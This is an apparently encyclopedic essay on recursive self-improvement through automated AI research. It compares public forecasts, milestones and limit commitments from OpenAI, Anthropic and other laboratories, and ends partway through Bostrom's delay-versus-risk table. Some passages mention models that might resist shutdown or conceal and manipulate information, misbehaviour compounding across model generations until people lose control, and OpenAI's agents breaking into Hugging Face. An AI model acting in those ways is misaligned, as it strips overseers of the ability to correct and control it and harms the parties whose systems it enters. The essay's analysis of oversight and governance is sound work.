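# Recursive self-improvement through automated AI research: should laboratories publicly commit to a desired trajectory?

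## What self-improving AI research is, and what committing to a trajectory would mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help design and train more capable successors, which then contribute more to the next round. Computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly as a problem for later generations. It is now a practical matter because the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those systems for part of the work of building the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the practice was already established at the leading companies, where researchers often used new models in their work before releasing them publicly.

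How far recursive self-improvement goes is partly a matter of choice. The question is whether an AI laboratory should choose a desired trajectory and publicly commit to it. "Trajectory" here means the long-run course of AI development: how fast it goes, who directs it and what kind of society it leads to.

### How a frontier model gets built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings. A computer adjusts these settings automatically, little by little, as the model processes text and, later, attempts scored tasks. Laboratory staff design the procedure: the structure of the model, the data, the training tasks and the tests.

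The work usually begins with an idea, say that a different mix of data would make the model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code to try it and runs an experiment on a small model, because a full-size training run can occupy a data centre for weeks or months. If the idea also works at larger scales, it goes into the full run, which engineers watch for crashes. Staff then evaluate what the finished model can do and what harm it might cause, and use the results to help decide what to try next. Toner and colleagues divide these jobs between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks.

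AI has taken on more of the engineering than of any other part of AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described engineers who give Claude, the company's AI model, a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method. The essay also reports that Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The result therefore does not mean that real models now train 52 times faster.

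Results for other steps are more mixed. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) collects public test scores for a range of them. By December 2025, an AI system could rerun the code behind published papers and reproduce their results in about 95% of cases on a standard benchmark. Post-training, where developers tune a raw model into a useful one, was harder. In April 2026, the best AI agents scored 25 to 28% when working on small open models, compared with 51% for versions tuned by human experts. AI also produces training material and does some of the grading. One company employee told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone.

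Automation has advanced least in choosing what to work on. Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that models often fail altogether to produce interesting hypotheses and research agendas. It adds that dividing scarce computing power between rival projects is a matter of office politics, which looks much harder to automate than coding.

In one Anthropic experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week; the agents closed 97%, over 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another experiment, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher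 had taken an unproductive detour and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So the models can catch a researcher's mistakes fairly often, but their judgment is still well short of a researcher's best.

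This shortfall may matter less than it seems to. Clark thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, since the field mostly advances when people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale it again. *When AI builds itself* makes the same argument, but Clark co-wrote that essay, so it isn't independent support. The opposing view is that picking the right problem is the part of research that counts, so a system without that judgement would be no more than a very good assistant. Anthropic concedes that nobody knows whether present training methods can produce that judgement.

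### The loop and its three stages

Self-improving AI research is a feedback loop. A laboratory's current model helps staff write code and run experiments, so they find improvements sooner. Those improvements go into the next model, which is better at the same work, so staff find the next ones sooner still.

Whether the gains build up or die away depends on how much research help each new model adds and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the two using a "reproduction number", as in epidemiology. If each round's gain in research ability produces a larger gain in the next, after accounting for the growing difficulty, the gains compound. Below that threshold, AI still speeds up research, but the gains do not compound. On this account, the threshold does not correspond to any particular level of machine intelligence.

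The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" means only that the process acts on itself, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. No single program has to rewrite its own code. A new model is usually a separate product that an older model helped to make. Researchers also use "self-improvement" for much smaller things, such as a model revising its own draft answer. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that this shared vocabulary hides enormous differences in ambition and risk.

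It helps to split the process into three stages, according to who is in charge of what.

In the earliest stage, AI assists researchers. A person runs the project and gives the AI individual steps, such as writing a function, finding a bug or summarising results. The person checks each output and decides what happens next.

Later, AI does research under human direction. People choose the goal and judge the outcome, while the system plans the work, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the results. OpenAI described something close to this in September 2026, when it said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

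The most extreme form is fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next without meaningful human direction, supervision or understanding. This requires more than an automated AI researcher, a system that chooses research questions, runs experiments and interprets results with little human input. A laboratory could have thousands of automated researchers while its staff still decided whether to train a successor and understood enough to make an informed decision.

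Many people in the field expect AI to progress gradually from helping with coding to doing science autonomously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them described this progression. One professor expected that by the end "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove the humans. The sample is small (182 people were invited) and was partly recruited through personal contacts, so it is better evidence of how insiders picture the process than of how likely it is.

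A laboratory is rarely at the same stage in all its work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open AI model for mathematics and search, rates the autonomy of AI in the developers' own workflow on a five-level scale. The ratings range from level two, where AI carries out procedures that people have specified, to level four, where it plans and executes independently within objectives that people have set. Operational tasks left much more room for autonomy than design tasks. At level five, the AI also identifies the research objectives, which is probably the best single marker of the change from directed research to research that people no longer steer.

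Autonomy and speed are different things, and arguments about RSI often run them together. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI progress accelerate sharply. It could in principle begin while people still set the direction, and a fully autonomous process could turn out to be slow. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would unfold:

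- AI takes over a growing share of the work and each gain speeds up the next, until research runs a hundred or a thousand times faster than people alone could manage.
- Automation spreads in the same way, but the discoveries get too expensive and progress levels off early.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project takes half as long, and no further improvement in coding will shorten it.
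- Automation keeps exposing new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go very fast with people still at the centre of it.

The participants could not find evidence that would settle in advance which view is right, since each side could explain results that seemed to favour the other. Anyone choosing a trajectory now must therefore do so without knowing which is right.

### Where the idea comes from

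Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. (The usual word for AI of this kind is now "superintelligence".)

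The argument's main step is hard to fault. It shows that a machine of this kind could improve on itself, but not how quickly, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. It also starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, whereas today's loop began with systems that were worse than their makers at most of the work of AI research.

Good favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. But he wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

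Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted that passage and thought that Good had not followed it through. A machine of the sort Good described would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and he gave the essay at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. By "singularity" he meant the point at which existing models of the world have to be thrown away, because intelligence greater than human is driving events. He would be surprised, he said, if it came before 2005 or after 2030. (Usage has loosened since: Clark now applies the word to a period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, and believes that its early stages have begun.)

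People still use Vinge's reasons for thinking the singularity unavoidable. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it weaker than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. Yet he thought people could still influence the outcome. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions", he wrote, and he compared the situation to an avalanche, which a small push can start and perhaps guide, though the right push may be unclear. A laboratory that commits to a trajectory is likewise betting that an early choice can influence what follows.

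### Forecasts, milestones and commitments

Public statements about the future of AI come in at least four kinds, and readers easily mistake one for another.

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. For example, a laboratory might say, "We expect AI to be doing most AI research by 2030." Clark estimates a 60% or higher chance that AI research with no human involvement will arrive by the end of 2028, a view he calls reluctant. Someone whose forecast fails was wrong but hasn't broken a promise.

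A milestone is a target with a date, such as "By the end of 2029 we aim to have a system that can carry a research project from question to result." Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports another example, OpenAI's plan to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028. From a milestone, the public learns what a company is trying to build and by when, but may not learn what the company wants to happen afterwards.

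A destination commitment is a public promise to work towards a described end state. For instance, a company might say, "We will work towards a world in which AI does most of the research and elected governments decide how people use the results." Such a promise covers years of conduct, and it can be difficult to tell at any point whether the company is keeping it.

A limit commitment is a promise not to pass a stated point, either at all or until a stated condition is met. For example, a company might promise, "We will not let an AI system train its own successor until outside inspectors confirm that our staff can follow the process and stop it." If the point and the condition are clear enough, it is possible to identify the day a company breaks the promise.

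This confusion can make a forecast from the head of a laboratory sound like a bystander's, although the laboratory is helping to bring the event about. It can also lead readers to mistake a milestone for a vision of the future. And a company that says it *expects* to pause under certain conditions is predicting its own behaviour, which is weaker than promising to pause.

Whether a trajectory is desirable and whether a laboratory should publicly commit to it are separate questions. Desirability depends on more than speed, since a person might welcome very fast research under human direction but reject equally fast research with nobody in charge. Whether a laboratory should commit depends on what a public promise would change, whom it would bind and what the laboratory would give up by making it.

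People who agree on which trajectory is best can disagree about whether laboratories should publicly commit to one, and vice versa. Someone may believe that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement would be a disaster and still want no company to publish a desired trajectory, because they think a private firm has no standing to choose one for everybody else. Someone who hasn't decided which trajectory is best may want every laboratory to declare its own, so that outsiders can object while there is still time. Someone who wants rapid automation might favour a declaration because it would attract support, or oppose it because a written promise could slow the work.

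Committing to a destination requires a fairly definite idea of a good outcome, but people who want quite different futures could still agree on a line that no laboratory should cross yet.

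## What the leading laboratories say they are aiming for

OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target date for an automated AI researcher. In November 2026 it also pledged not to build superintelligence if doing so would mean people lost control of their future. Anthropic has reportedly told investors that its business depends on "closing the loop", and warned them that it doesn't expect to be able to leave model-building safely to Claude alone. Both companies want to automate research, and each has described a version of it that it regards as unacceptable or unsafe. Whether their aims are compatible with these limits depends on the exact wording, which changed considerably between 2025 and late 2026.

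### OpenAI

OpenAI proposed limits on AI progress well before it set itself a date for automating research. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreement to cap how much the most advanced systems could gain in capability each year. It also called for an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power and could restrict what the developer did with the result. Both proposals were for the whole industry. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an authority might later require.

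By June 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was describing self-improvement as already under way. In an essay on his personal blog he called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes another line from the essay, "We are past the event horizon". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing inside it can return. This forecast is fatalistic, because if nobody can turn the process back, there is little left to choose except how to prepare for it.

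eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, citing the technology site Engadget, reports that in October 2025 Altman predicted that OpenAI would have an AI assistant working at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since treated both as goals, so they belong with the milestones.

Altman (2026) described the wider destination the following April in *Our principles*. He contrasted a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power "in a decentralized way". He committed OpenAI to the second, and added that democratic processes, not laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions about AI. This is a loose destination commitment. It leaves open how many companies count as a handful, and whether it would be enough for everyone to have access to a powerful model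 that one firm owns and can withdraw.

The same principles also allow OpenAI to change its positions. Altman wrote that being ready to do so is the only way to cope with an unpredictable future, and gave the example that the company might one day trade some of its users' freedom for more protection against harm. He did promise, without qualification, that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why the principles change. He also predicted periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". The prediction leaves open what OpenAI would do if the others declined to take part.

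Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, were blunter about what they did not want. "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want," they wrote in June. It would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous. People would keep the job of deciding what is worth doing. Yet the first of the three main goals they set for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher. (The others are to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

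Those two positions are consistent if the automated researcher leaves an important part of research to people. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, require the system to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", but they give no test for any of these conditions. "Connected to people" could describe a laboratory where a scientist approves every training run, or one where a scientist only reads a weekly summary.

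The two men also softened the March 2028 target. They reported an "internal belief" that by then OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with its own staff. This is a forecast, and it would be hard to prove wrong. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were already running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Measured by hours, AI was doing a significant fraction of the work about nineteen months early, although it had hardly begun to choose the projects. The two men did not specify whether they meant hours worked or control over which projects to pursue.

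In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) returned to the harder target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reported strong progress towards that target and announced that the company had reached the intern goal. OpenAI defined a research intern as an AI that completes clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set this milestone and judged for itself that it had met it. The definition gives no success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in, which matters because more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The claim may well be fair, since an intern can need that much help, but outsiders have no standard to check it against.

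In its September report, OpenAI wrote that the benefits of automated research "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. It admitted that it did not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely, but it closed by calling progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission. These statements suggest that OpenAI wants self-improving AI, would like it to come slowly enough to control, and hasn't decided whether it wants the fully autonomous version.

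The report also contains a limit commitment. If OpenAI finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping" the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are sufficient, and it could keep the promise by slowing down without stopping. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same holiday weekend Pachocki published his own post, urging companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

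OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, which appeared after the company's agents broke into the AI firm Hugging Face in July 2026, sets the aim of a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, and no company or oligopoly controls the economy or the basic structure of society. This adds to the April principles by ruling out dominance by one firm, which a successful automated researcher might produce if a single laboratory had it well before everyone else.

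In the autumn Altman put more emphasis on limits. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported that he wrote in early November that the need for people to keep control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress". The Security Council rule is more demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and applies before training starts.

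### OpenAI's pledge of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned that language into a company position in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they put forward two principles for standards that the whole industry would share:

- There should be limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would change over time.
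- Before a developer goes past each of a series of capability thresholds, it should have to demonstrate that it has adequate safeguards.

They also pledged that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future, and said that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same pledge.

The reason for the first principle is that even a perfectly aligned system could be a problem, since "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (from the post, quoted in Mint). The limits could rise as developers gain confidence in their safety, security and alignment techniques, and as human capabilities grow.

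This limit on AI's level of intelligence goes further than the cap on speed that OpenAI floated in 2023. Under a yearly speed limit, AI would still pass any given level eventually, whereas a limit on the level would hold it there until somebody decided to raise it. Who makes that decision would also matter much more. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman wrote that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is not a matter for the laboratories alone. Altman said that society would have to decide.

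The phrase "smart relative to people" leaves a lot undefined. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a single comparison requires deciding what to count. OpenAI suggests starting from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. The comparison also depends on which people are the standard. A limit relative to one unaided expert is much tighter than a limit relative to a large institution whose staff all use AI. If growth in "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, each new model could help raise the limit on the next one. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

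The second principle would be easier for an inspector to apply, because the developer has to produce evidence before it moves on. Even so, OpenAI conceded that interpreting the standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". In the post, OpenAI presents both principles as the basis of shared standards that would apply to everyone. Those standards don't yet exist, and OpenAI did not announce that it would stop at a particular threshold on its own.

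The pledge is therefore the only part that binds OpenAI itself. It is a limit commitment, and its language is about as strong as a company could use, since it includes the possibility of giving up the technology for good. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Altman and Brockman have also rejected a gradual transfer of control to AI, whether accidental or intended, so the pledge presumably covers a slow loss of control as well as a sudden one. Its weakness is that it forbids building superintelligence *in a way that* surrenders control, and nobody can yet say which ways those are. A company could sincerely believe it was keeping this promise until it discovered it had broken it, and by then the people it had made the promise to could no longer enforce it.

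OpenAI can meet its March 2028 milestone and still keep its pledge, because an automated AI researcher working under human supervision is neither superintelligence nor fully autonomous RSI. The milestone and the pledge are harder to reconcile on timing. When Altman and Brockman published the post, the milestone was about sixteen months away, but the limits were still a proposal without thresholds, measurements or anyone to set them. In principle the limits come first, because the September report makes going ahead conditional on human control. But the report doesn't describe any finding that would make OpenAI miss the date. Managers will find it much easier to plan around a deadline than an unspecified standard.

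Altman and Pachocki would answer that reaching the milestone would help OpenAI keep to the limit, since they think the company needs automated researchers to make enough progress on alignment. If so, OpenAI has to build a system that makes AI progress harder to control in order to learn how to control it. Success then depends on whether the alignment results come early enough, which no public statement can guarantee.

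### Anthropic

Anthropic's statements from the first half of 2026 are mostly forecasts. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that a research agenda from the Anthropic Institute, a body within the company, described early signs of AI speeding up AI research and development. The article also included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast that an AI will probably be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028.

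A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because research judgement doesn't improve with more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's systems would still spread through the economy and change it. Anthropic included this future "for completeness" and thought it unlikely.

In the second, AI does most of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. An authoritarian government could use the same productivity to watch its whole population, and anyone could use it to tailor manipulation to each individual. Anthropic thought this was probably where things were heading.

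In the third future, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors, the supply of computing power largely determines the pace, and people mostly oversee and verify the work of an expanding "virtual lab". Anthropic was least certain about alignment in this future. The models might solve the problem themselves, or might be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. People might also be unable to build the tools needed to find out which of these was happening.

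Anthropic wrote that what comes next depends partly on "what we choose to do", but it didn't say which future it would choose. It ranked the three futures by likelihood and by how much time each would give society to adapt. Its warnings about the third suggest some preference for the second, though the second worried Anthropic too. This implied preference falls short of a commitment to a particular future. In statements the same month, OpenAI at least described something it did not want.

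Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. It said a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. If such verification were possible, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

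This is a forecast of the company's own behaviour, and it depends on two conditions that Anthropic does not control. Anthropic says it attached them because a laboratory that stopped alone would only change who was in front. In the essay, it also makes a firmer but modest promise that the Anthropic Institute will do research and take action to help build the systems a pause would require, and outsiders can at least look for the results.

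Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* quotes the company's claim in the filing that an abundance of AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. Anthropic also warns in the filing that its models could try to resist shutdown and could conceal or manipulate information.

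In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz closely examines the relevant parts of Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. On his reading, "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. This is one commentator's summary of a long legal document, and he criticizes how little attention Anthropic gives the danger in it. If he is right, the filing is Anthropic's clearest statement of intent on the subject, whereas in June the company had presented the loop as something that might happen to the field.

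Anthropic warned in an amended filing that it might soon reach its own internal threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company said that no current model had passed the threshold, and that in the past it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. It does not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding of the process. It was considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

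Whether the plan conflicts with the warning depends on what "closing the loop" means. *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a future stage at which agents can build and train models themselves and Claude continuously improves Claude. If the filing uses it in that sense, Anthropic has told investors that it must reach a stage it does not expect to be able to reach safely. If the filing means a faster loop that people still direct, the two statements agree, and the business plan is the second of the June futures. The phrase allows both readings, so it could reassure both investors and safety researchers.

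Anthropic's warning that it does not "currently" expect to be able to do this safely is a forecast, not a refusal. Companies put risks into a prospectus partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't told. The warning would become a limit commitment if Anthropic wrote into its safety rules that it would not do this until it could do it safely. When it filed the amendment, it was only considering a change of that kind.

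### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Recursive

The other large developers have said less about the self-improvement loop than about who should get the results. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He set Meta the aim of "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which he contrasted with a future in which a central system automates all valuable work and people live on a share of what it produces. This is a destination commitment about distribution, and Meta could meet it through a research process that people direct or through one they no longer understand.

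Microsoft's position is more restrictive. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, set out the aim of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that work on particular human problems, within limits and under human control. The next month he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system if it had the potential to run away from people. He did not describe how anyone would recognise that potential in time, and OpenAI's similar pledge a year later has the same gap.

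At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it, and that such a system would carry risks. He did not say whether Google should try to close the loop. xAI, Elon Musk's company, gives its mission as understanding the universe, which is compatible with almost any arrangement between people and machines.

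For some newer firms, self-improving AI is the product. The start-up Recursive is named after it. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the technology analyst Michael Spencer's observation that the latest very large seed rounds (the first investments in new companies) went to AI start-ups focused on this trend. A company that raises its first money by promising self-improving AI has much less freedom than Google or Microsoft to decide later not to build it.

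### The statements side by side

The dates in the table are for milestones. No limit combines a date, a measurement and an outside judge, though OpenAI's second principle would provide at least the measurement if developers agreed on the thresholds.

| Date | Laboratory | Statement | Kind | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI | A "larval version" of RSI has begun (TechRadar quotes the same essay on the "event horizon") | Forecast | Whether anyone can still choose the direction |
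| October 2025 | OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026, AI researcher by March 2028 (eWeek) | Milestone | How much human help the systems may need |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | People should hold power over AI in a decentralised way (Altman) | Destination commitment | How much concentration is too much |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Automating everything is not the future it wants; an automated AI researcher is a main goal (Altman and Pachocki) | Destination commitment and milestone | Which research decisions stay with people |
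| September 2026 | OpenAI | Will slow or stop if the safety risk is unacceptable (OpenAI) | Limit commitment | What is unacceptable, and who other than OpenAI decides |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (NDTV Profit) | Limit commitment | How to tell beforehand that control is at risk |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Limits on intelligence relative to people; proof of safeguards at each threshold (Mint) | Proposed limits for the whole industry | Who sets the limits, and which people are the standard |
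| June 2026 | Anthropic | Three possible futures, with substantial automation under human direction the likeliest (Anthropic) | Forecast | Which future the company wants |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Expects to slow or pause if others verifiably do so (Anthropic) | Forecast of its own conduct | The trigger, the end point and the adjudicator |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | "Closing the loop" is the core business plan, on Mowshowitz's reading | Milestone without a date | Whether people remain in the loop |
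| Late 2026 | Anthropic | Does not currently expect fully autonomous model-building to be safe (UA.News) | Forecast | What would change the assessment |
| July 2025 | Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Destination commitment | Who or what directs the research |
| November and December 2025 | Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence; no system that could run away from people | Destination and limit commitments | How to recognise such a system in time |
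| January 2026 | Google DeepMind | Unclear whether the loop can close without people | Forecast | Whether the company would try to close it |

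## The case for automating AI research as fast as possible

The argument for speed starts from a shortage of researchers. Each good scientist takes about 25 years to educate and train, but the owner of a trained AI model can run as many equally skilled copies as the available chips allow. If one copy can do a researcher's job, a laboratory with enough computing power can have a hundred thousand researchers almost at once. Advocates would put those copies to work on AI first, since better AI makes every copy more useful, and then on medicine, energy and the rest of science. They argue that cures would arrive sooner, and that anyone who slows the process bears some responsibility for the people who die waiting.

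Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the hoped-for result in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would fit roughly a century of progress in biology into about a decade. According to a response in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he thought other advances were possible within five to ten years of such AI arriving, including cures for most physical and mental illness and faster economic growth than the Industrial Revolution brought. Because Amodei assumed that people would by then have dealt with AI's dangers, his essay doesn't address how much danger people should accept to get these benefits.

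The step from faster AI research to fewer deaths is less certain than the earlier ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously. But he doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world.

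Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded the start-up Recursive (in full, Recursive Superintelligence), has explained why he personally takes part. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, says that he has lost sleep over the question for more than a decade and gives three reasons:

- Superintelligence could end much of the suffering that disease, poverty and environmental damage now cause, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks.
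- People will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so it is better for those who care about safety to be among the builders.
- Self-improving methods can make AI safer. He cites tools that he and his colleagues have worked on, such as Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates many different kinds of hostile prompt to find out where a model fails.

Clune offers no numbers for his first reason. His second is weaker because it matters when self-improving AI arrives as well as whether it does, and a new company with money and talented staff probably brings the date forward. Evidence supports his third reason, since these tools do find weaknesses that people miss. They work on models that people can still test and patch, but nobody knows how well they would work on a system much more capable than its testers.

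### What a year's delay costs

The trade-off between speed and safety can be roughly quantified. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all of them, postponing it for a year means roughly 60 million preventable deaths. If it goes wrong and kills everyone, about 8.2 billion people die. Sixty million is about 0.7% of 8.2 billion, so a year's delay saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it cuts the risk of universal death by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would be worth a year's wait, but cutting it to 9.5% would not.

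This test is easy to pass for someone who thinks the risk is 10% and that safety research is going well. It is much harder if they think the risk is 1%, because the year would then have to remove almost three-quarters of the danger.

The figure depends on several assumptions, and most of the realistic changes to them make delay look better:

| Change to the assumptions | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
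|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points |
| Superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths | 0.4 points |
| It would give each person it saves ten more years, not centuries | Less than 0.2 points |
| The risk of universal death is 50% to begin with | 0.4 points |
| Each year of waiting also carries a 0.1% risk of extinction from some other cause, which superintelligence would have removed | 0.8 points |
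| One future person counts for each person now alive | 0.4 points |
| A hundred future people count for each person now alive | 0.007 points |

In the ten-year case, 60 million people lose ten years each through the delay, while a catastrophe would take an average of 40 years or more from 8.2 billion people. When the starting risk is high, a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify waiting, because the delay leads to deaths only if the earlier launch would have succeeded. Delivering the cures slowly makes no difference by itself, since a year's delay pushes the whole process back by a year.

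Whether future people count makes by far the largest difference to whether delay is worthwhile. Because there could be very many of them, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth years of delay if they count at all. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, but in the new paper he deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

The calculation also applies only if the whole world waits. If a single laboratory stops for a year while its rivals carry on, it may delay superintelligence by only a few weeks, so fewer people would die during the delay, but there would also be much less extra time for safety work.

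### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die from the operation but will die from the disease without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some critics use.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

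"Now or never" is an artificial choice, since people could also launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
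|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
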